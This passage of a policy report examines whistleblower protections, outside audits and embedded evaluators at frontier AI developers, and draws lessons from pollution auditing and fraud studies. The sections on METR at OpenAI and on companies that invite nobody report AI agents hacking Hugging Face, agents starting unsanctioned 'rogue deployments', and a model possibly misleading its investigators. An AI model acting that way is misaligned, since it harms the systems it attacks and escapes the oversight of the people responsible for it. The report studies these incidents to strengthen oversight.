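| Has revenue of $600 million and then publishes a framework that promises the test | Any later failure to run it | The same breach | As in the first row |

In the first case, the company is too small for SB 53 to require a framework. It never promised to run the test, so skipping it broke neither a promise nor the law. The engineer maintains servers and is probably not a covered employee, so the law probably wouldn't protect a report about a lawful danger either. Because the company skipped the test that would have shown whether there was a danger, even a covered colleague would need other evidence, such as an earlier version of the model that gave expert help with a pathogen.

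If the engineer goes to the attorney general anyway, the company may be free to fire them. Luskin argues that California's courts offer another remedy, since employees can sue when a dismissal violates public policy. That might help, but only if a judge found a public policy against skipping a test that no statute requires.

The engineer is in a much stronger position if the company has claimed to have run the test. SB 53's ban on false statements also applies to small frontier developers, so the engineer can report a suspected violation under section 1102.5 and has the computing logs as evidence. Staff at a company that makes no claims about testing therefore have less to report than staff at one that lies.

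With $600 million in revenue, the company must have a framework, and lacking one is a violation that any employee may report. Outsiders can already see that the framework is missing, but they don't know how the company handled a specific danger without one, and the engineer can report that. Skipping the test is not itself a violation unless the company has promised the test in a framework. If the company writes in its framework only that it "may" test for biological dangers, the engineer would have very little to report.

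The AI Act avoids this problem by requiring the evaluation as well as the paperwork. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. The duty applies to this model whatever the company's revenue. The company could argue that its other tests were sufficient, since the article does not list every test by name. But the engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach.

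The federal bill would not require the engineer to belong to a safety team. But no federal statute requires the test, so the engineer would have to show that the employer failed to respond appropriately to a substantial danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The employee must show both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate, and the employer can point to any response, even a cosmetic one.

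Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* is more hopeful, arguing that the bill covers companies that circumvent their internal protocols and would have protected employees who complained about rushed tests of GPT-4o. The bill as introduced does not mention internal protocols, so a rushed or skipped test would probably qualify only if the employee could also point to a danger. The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law, so reporting a breach of SB 53 would not by itself bring federal protection.

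### Reports received so far

There are no official figures yet for reports from AI insiders in California in 2026. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send the governor and Legislature an annual summary of reports from covered employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summary will combine the reports and omit names, and it may exclude most reports that other staff make under section 1102.5. The AI Office does not appear to have published a count of reports made through its tool.

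A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because employees may keep quiet if they expect nothing to happen. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Respondents may be unusually worried, but California apparently saw a need for expertise too. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert.

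### Proposals to close the gaps

Outside evaluators are among the best placed to notice that a developer reported its results selectively, but they have some of the weakest protection. Many work under unpaid partnerships, but the federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work. Ganz and Koch say that SB 53 lost its protection for evaluators at the last minute, so a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from warning a regulator. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, whether or not the developer pays them.

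An employee may also want an independent evaluator to judge whether a skipped test matters. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who shares confidential material with a private research group. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting disclosure to researchers, the press or the public when official channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious, but never disclosure of classified information. For now, insiders can use Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, to ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential details.

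Developers have more reason to fear for their trade secrets when insiders report to a private expert than when they report to an attorney general, who can keep reports confidential. A private expert has no official duty to do so and may also advise a competitor. Limiting this protected channel to vetted evaluators who accept a duty of confidentiality would address much of this concern.

The federal bill would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers, but an employee who doesn't know this may still obey one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that broad agreements discourage reports even when a court would not enforce them. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and forbid companies to impose such agreements. This would give workers across the country the protection that SB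 53 already gives covered employees.

Fear of losing shares can keep staff quiet as effectively as a contract. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the salary, "double back pay" comes to about one year's normal pay for each year lost, so it only replaces what the engineer lost. They therefore want the bill to name equity explicitly. They would also protect the visas of foreign staff, presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million, compared with $10,000 in California.

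Awards would give insiders an incentive to report. The federal bill offers none, but Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes separate bills that would pay people, including non-citizens, for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. An award scheme modelled on the SEC's would work poorly with SB 53's penalties, because 30% of the maximum $1 million fine is $300,000, much less than the engineer's annual pay. In Europe, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so an award of 10% of the maximum fine on a company with $5 billion in turnover would be $15 million.

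## What evaluators and auditors learn inside a company

An employee who reports a skipped test can disclose only the records they have seen, whereas an auditor can ask for the rest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a detailed proposal for how auditors of frontier developers should work. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models and so have an interest in more evaluation.

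### What an audit would examine

Under the proposal, auditors check a company's claims and practices on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, which includes who makes decisions, who writes the safety documents and what pressures those people are under. The hardware matters because records of its use can reveal a training run the company never announced, and gaps in those records may mean that the company is careless or hiding something.

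To verify a claim of internal testing, an auditor would need the test logs, the identity of the tested model and the minutes of the release decision. These come from different parts of the company.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Its board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Each conclusion would lapse when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

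### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The scale measures confidence in the audit's finding, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the findings can support | Status in January 2026 |
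|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information | Much of what the company says | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Less of what the company says | A broader view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Little | Firmer conclusions about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
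| AAL-4 | Enough to check for deliberate deception | Nothing that would hide a major deception | That the company did not materially deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Such reviews can be fairly light. A later one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

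A reviewer who has only the company's report can find that its argument fails. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic was expected to revise the report. But such a reviewer would not discover a bad test result that the company had left out, which is the main reason to want AAL-2 or higher.

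### Auditing one model and judging the company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor assesses a model correctly but misjudges the company that made it. They describe four forms of this error.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A developer has unfinished versions, research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. If one of 20 versions lacks safeguards, an auditor who examines one at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance may be zero if the auditor examines the version the company suggests.

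Configuration drift means that the system has changed since the audit, or was never quite the one the auditor saw. The company may keep the same model but loosen a filter, add a tool or rewrite the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok 4 within days of its release.

Another error is to assume that a system is safe because its parts are. A model may refuse a dangerous request made in one conversation yet help when the request is split into harmless-looking pieces across several. It may also do damage when other software lets it act over a long period. Conversely, good controls can make a worrying model fairly safe.

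The last form concerns security. A company can store a model's weights insecurely even if its public product is well protected. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without the filters that the auditor judged effective.

About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face hack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release, so even a perfect audit of its products would have missed these agents. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

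### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original agreement was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in drafts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and used about $400,000 worth in the investigation.

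OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' misbehavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and repairs, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

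Those exclusions covered much of what an outsider would want to know about the company. The investigators were inside the building and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they did not ask about management's handling of safety, including the warnings that two employees had sent to executives.

The investigation was detailed within its scope. The researchers read, or had software read, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR said this selection was incomplete, and on the third visit it received 1,196 transcripts found by a much simpler search. To check this larger set, METR randomly sampled 100 of the agents' messages from a separate record and looked for the transcript each came from. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant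 messages. Any auditor could use this method to check whether a company has handed over everything, if a second record exists.

METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. It also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR could not verify that the transcripts were unedited and relied on OpenAI's assurance, though it saw no sign of editing.

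Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice. It had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

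OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that, apart from redactions it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its staff knew that their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. They acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

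### Critics and METR's defense

METR had made a similar admission about its early 2026 pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability" and says that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that were not very relevant. The companies did not, however, have the right to approve the public report as a whole.

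Critics think these weaknesses extend beyond the terms of one study. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where having lived with or dated someone at the client would generally count as a conflict of interest.

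*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that evaluators have also come under attack for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. This complaint concerns the opposite bias from Gyges's, since an evaluator who belongs to a movement worried about AI may be too quick to find danger, while one who is friends with a company's staff may be too lenient.

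Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, gives the best defense of METR's approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Outsiders should therefore work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but not that they made the right judgment calls. Publishing the evidence also exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly.

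This defense works fairly well for the report on the hack. METR published its methods and many extracts, though not its prompts or code, so a reader who suspects it of leniency can examine its reasoning. But readers can't examine evidence that no one could collect because it fell outside the agreed questions. Publishing evidence also doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because a company can end the arrangement when it dislikes the results.

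### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Under these terms Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports. The comparison with banks is still generous, since Anthropic could ask METR to leave and a bank can't do that to its supervisors.

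The first large result concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but again used free computing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

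The researchers could also compare Anthropic's private risk report from August with the published version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

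Nothing in the public version was false, but no outsider could have known how close the figure was. The difference also affected the conclusion. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

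Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that there were redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This report does worse by Cotra's standard of open evidence than the one on the hack, even though METR had far more time and access.

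A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the need to keep material from competitors does not justify keeping it from Parliament. That is a strong argument, and under the proposal for AI audits, some regulators would also see unredacted reports. Anthropic could reply that a committee has less practice than a regulator in guarding such secrets, but the company could let members read the report under supervision.

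### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company. The table compares two of these arrangements with METR's earlier work.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
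|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days, July and August | Eleven weeks to late October, then continuing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | One incident | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert their makers' control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff access | Nine researchers interviewed | About fifteen interviews | Approved employees, others after telling OpenAI | Not specified |
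| Limits on publication | Redactions | Redactions | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

The Transluce pilot comes closest to checking a company's claims about its internal testing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce staff will examine some of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, along with transcripts and safety cases, to see how well the tests capture such behavior. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

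Transluce may study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, and the Hugging Face hack mostly involved such a model. The full findings, including those the public can't see, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to examine training, tests and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In its first assessment, METR looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts. METR chooses what to look for within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

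Critics say the program falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee would therefore have to let OpenAI know before telling Apollo about a skipped test, and after the dismissals in October few people may want to.

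Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The confirmation rule is sensible because a casual remark may be wrong, but when a company decides to ignore a result, the best evidence of that decision is often somebody's memory.

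Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is probably its most useful right. When a company says nothing, readers can assume it has nothing to report, and a published refusal corrects that impression. But the company may have a good commercial reason to refuse. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, so someone still has to judge whether OpenAI is protecting confidential information or withholding an unfavorable finding.

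### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, came between these promises and OpenAI's program. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

The pledge sets no minimum level of access, and the "or" lets a company choose an evaluator who tests one model over an auditor who examines the whole company. A signer could invite a small firm for a week, control what the firm published and say that it had kept the pledge. The accord has no penalty for breaking the pledge, although a state could sue over a deceptive public promise, as California has done over OpenAI's earlier promises.

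OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible but points out that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, made on 12 September. A weak common pledge can give a company an easier standard to measure itself against. It also gives outsiders grounds to ask who a signer's evaluator is and what that evaluator was allowed to see.

### Companies that invite nobody

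All these evaluators worked at companies that already publish a lot. METR's pilot covered four of the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and none of those that didn't. Nobody has published comparable work from inside SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Safe Superintelligence. SpaceXAI itself summarized what its unnamed Grok 4.6 testers found, so readers have no independent conclusion to place on the AAL scale.

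Findings about one company's conduct don't transfer to another. METR found that Anthropic's private estimate was nearer to 2 than its public wording suggested, but this is no evidence about what Z.ai leaves out. Findings about the technology transfer better. METR judged that in February and March 2026 the agents inside four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to stop. Any company that uses equally capable agents internally probably has the same problem, and outsiders can reasonably ask how it monitors them.

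The methods can also be used at other companies, once somebody has the power to use them. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Based on METR's experience, these officials and auditors should ask for all the records from a period instead of the company's selection, and check against a second source that the records are complete. They should also establish in advance that they may report any refusal.

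When a developer releases its weights, as DeepSeek does, outsiders can already do much of the technical work, but they can't see its training records, internal models or decisions. Brundage and colleagues wrote their framework for closed models and consider only part of it relevant to open ones. A laboratory with no product gives outsiders nothing to test, so an auditor inside would be almost the only source of evidence, and would need the computing records to find out which models exist.

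A refusal to admit auditors is also stronger evidence of poor safety practices when acceptance is common. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all developers have sound safety practices. If only 10% of the sound ones and 5% of the others invite auditors, a developer that refuses has a 51% chance of being unsound, barely more than the 50% for developers overall. If 80% and 30% invite them, the chance rises to 78%. Some careful companies will refuse because of cost or secrecy, but every company that accepts makes it harder for the rest to refuse without raising suspicion.

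### Reasons to accept an audit

Suspicion alone will not persuade most developers to undergo an audit, since careless rivals can avoid the cost. Brundage and colleagues look to buyers, insurers, investors and the law for stronger incentives.

Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest rules for health and defense. Large businesses could do the same, which would save each of them the expense of examining a model separately. These requirements would put pressure on SpaceXAI, which sells to companies, including through Microsoft's catalogue. They would have little effect on a Chinese developer with mostly Chinese customers, and none on a laboratory that doesn't sell anything.

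Insurers find frontier AI hard to price, and some exclude the harm it causes. An audit would give them data and might help a developer get cheaper cover, or get cover at all. Under the proposal, governments would decide insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks and require explicit cover from developers that want public contracts. Insurance suits moderate losses best. A catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns, and a developer that could never pay the whole bill has little reason to insure against it.

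Investors may be the only outsiders with influence over a company like Safe Superintelligence. They could lose their money if its models prove dangerous or somebody steals the weights, so they could make an audit a condition of funding. But they might prefer that the company spend the time on research, and they wouldn't have to share the audit results with anyone.

If someone later sues the developer or a business that relied on its model, an audit can serve as evidence of reasonable care. But a company that wants this protection will look for the least demanding audit that a judge will accept.

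### When an audit becomes a formality

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". A company can advertise that it passed an audit whether the audit was rigorous or superficial, but a superficial audit is much weaker evidence that the company's claims are true. Suppose one in five claims of internal testing is false and auditors pass every true one. If a rigorous auditor catches 80% of the false claims, a claim that passes has about a 5% chance of being false. If a superficial auditor catches 10%, the chance is about 18%, barely below the 20% before the audit.

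Today's arrangements encourage superficial evaluations. The company chooses the evaluator, often sets the scope, and can decline to repeat the evaluation. An evaluator who asks awkward questions risks being replaced by one who doesn't, whether or not the company pays for the work. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, but still reported that the need for good relations with them affected its judgment.

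The proposed remedies mostly come from accounting. Auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. A nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, could revoke the accreditation of AI auditors who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues also want philanthropists, insurers and others to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are.

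Independence helps only if auditors have something worthwhile to check. An auditor who confirms that xAI followed a framework full of things it "may" do has established very little, which is the best reason to take Cotra's objection seriously. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Today, two competent auditors might test the same company differently and reach different verdicts, and its customers would have no standard for choosing between them.

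## What audit and whistleblowing have achieved in other industries

Outside audits of frontier AI developers and legal protection for AI whistleblowers are too new for anyone to have measured whether they make the companies safer. Researchers have better evidence from pollution control, accounting and healthcare, including one controlled experiment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit a factory for at most three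 years in a row and could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

The audit system still worked badly. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but an honest one cost about $800 to carry out at a typical textile factory, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

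- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

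Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot in chimney gas. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of plants were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

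Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

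The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests they helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant, and repeat measurements do little if auditors can still win clients with a reputation for leniency. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in the assignments, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

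Frontier AI auditing has so far copied little of this. Developers still choose their evaluators, including those that take no payment, and will continue to do so under the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of an audit reform depend on one another, changing who pays auditors will achieve little while developers still choose them.

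Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. Two teams that measure the dust in one chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers because they use the same method, and they can compare those numbers with a fixed limit. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons can give very different results when teams use different prompts and tools. A second team could still check whether the test logs exist, the company released the version it tested, and the same test gives the same score when run again, but it would find it much harder to check a conclusion that the risk is low.

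Frontier AI also has too few companies and auditors for parts of this method to work well. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified the reports of ten plants would have had an 89% chance of at least one repeat visit (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the engineers chose plants independently. At the same rate, an auditor with a single AI client would have an 80% chance of avoiding a repeat visit each year, so an overseer would need to repeat part of every audit. Random assignment is also awkward when an auditor needs months to understand a company. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

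Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, although they could be closed for it. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. An audit system for AI could likewise miss the developers that most need auditing.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Auditors are one of several groups that might discover what a company is hiding. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed the small, foreign and weak cases, and searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought it to light. The frauds are "alleged" because the companies settled, almost always without admitting anything.

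The company's own management or board revealed the problem in some of the cases, and someone else did in the other 152. Employees exposed 17% of these 152, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13% and auditors 10.5%. The SEC, whose job includes policing such fraud, exposed 7%. Journalists mattered more in the biggest cases, and their share rises to almost a quarter when cases are weighted by fines and settlements.

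Employees and industry regulators had an advantage because they came across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work. Auditors also had good access to evidence, but their incentives to expose fraud were poor. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who did not expose their client's fraud.

Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

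The study can count only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them would normally have escaped notice. The results suggest that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, though the figure ranges from 29% to 52% depending on the definition of fraud.

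The share for AI is probably lower. Short sellers can't bet against a developer that has no listed shares. An accounting fraud also tends to collapse when the money runs out, and the fall in the share price attracts lawyers and reporters. A skipped safety test causes no shortfall in the accounts, and if no disaster follows, nobody has a reason to look for it.

The 13% of frauds found by industry regulators is more encouraging. These regulators sometimes found fraud while using their powers to investigate something else. California's attorney general could do the same with the documents he demands from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, and so could the EU's AI Office whenever it inspects a model.

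### Paying whistleblowers

In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% in all other industries. The False Claims Act probably explains the difference. It lets a person who sues a company for cheating the federal government keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies get much of their income from the government, so their employees can often use the law. In the sample, those who sued successfully received $46.7 million on average.

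After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees who exposed fraud but did not pay them. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection affected how many frauds employees exposed. That is a discouraging precedent for California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI bill, which also offer protection but no reward. However, the study covers only two years after the act. Healthcare also differs from other industries in more than its rewards, although the gap between healthcare and other industries remained when the researchers controlled for some of these differences.

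Rewarding whistleblowers can also deter misconduct at companies that nobody has reported. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied four groups of successful whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the American health insurance program for older and disabled people. For each group, he compared spending on the suspect treatments with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. The suits led to $1.9 billion in settlements, but Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion in the first five years because providers billed less for the suspect treatments. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all such cases in 2018.

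These were among the largest successful suits, so a typical one surely saves less. Leder-Luis also does not estimate what would have happened without the reward law.

Berger and Lee studied how the SEC's whistleblower reward program, which started in 2011, affected accounting fraud. The program covered every listed company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. But some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws because a state pension fund owned their shares. Compared with those companies, the newly exposed ones became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. Berger and Lee inferred this likelihood from warning signs in the companies' accounts and did not count actual frauds. They also did not assess the program's costs.

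Whistleblowers seem to strengthen enforcement cases against financial misrepresentation. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues found that proceedings began sooner when a whistleblower was involved, and ended in higher fines and longer prison sentences. An earlier version of the research found that penalties were 30% higher and prison sentences nearly doubled, according to Compliance Week's *Study*. But whistleblowers may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would lead to heavier penalties anyway.

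Rewards have drawbacks too. An analysis of about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions, published by ProMarket, concluded that the SEC's whistleblower program appears to concentrate enforcement on the violations that are easiest to detect. If rewards for AI whistleblowers had the same effect, officials might receive many reports about late paperwork and few about the quality of tests.

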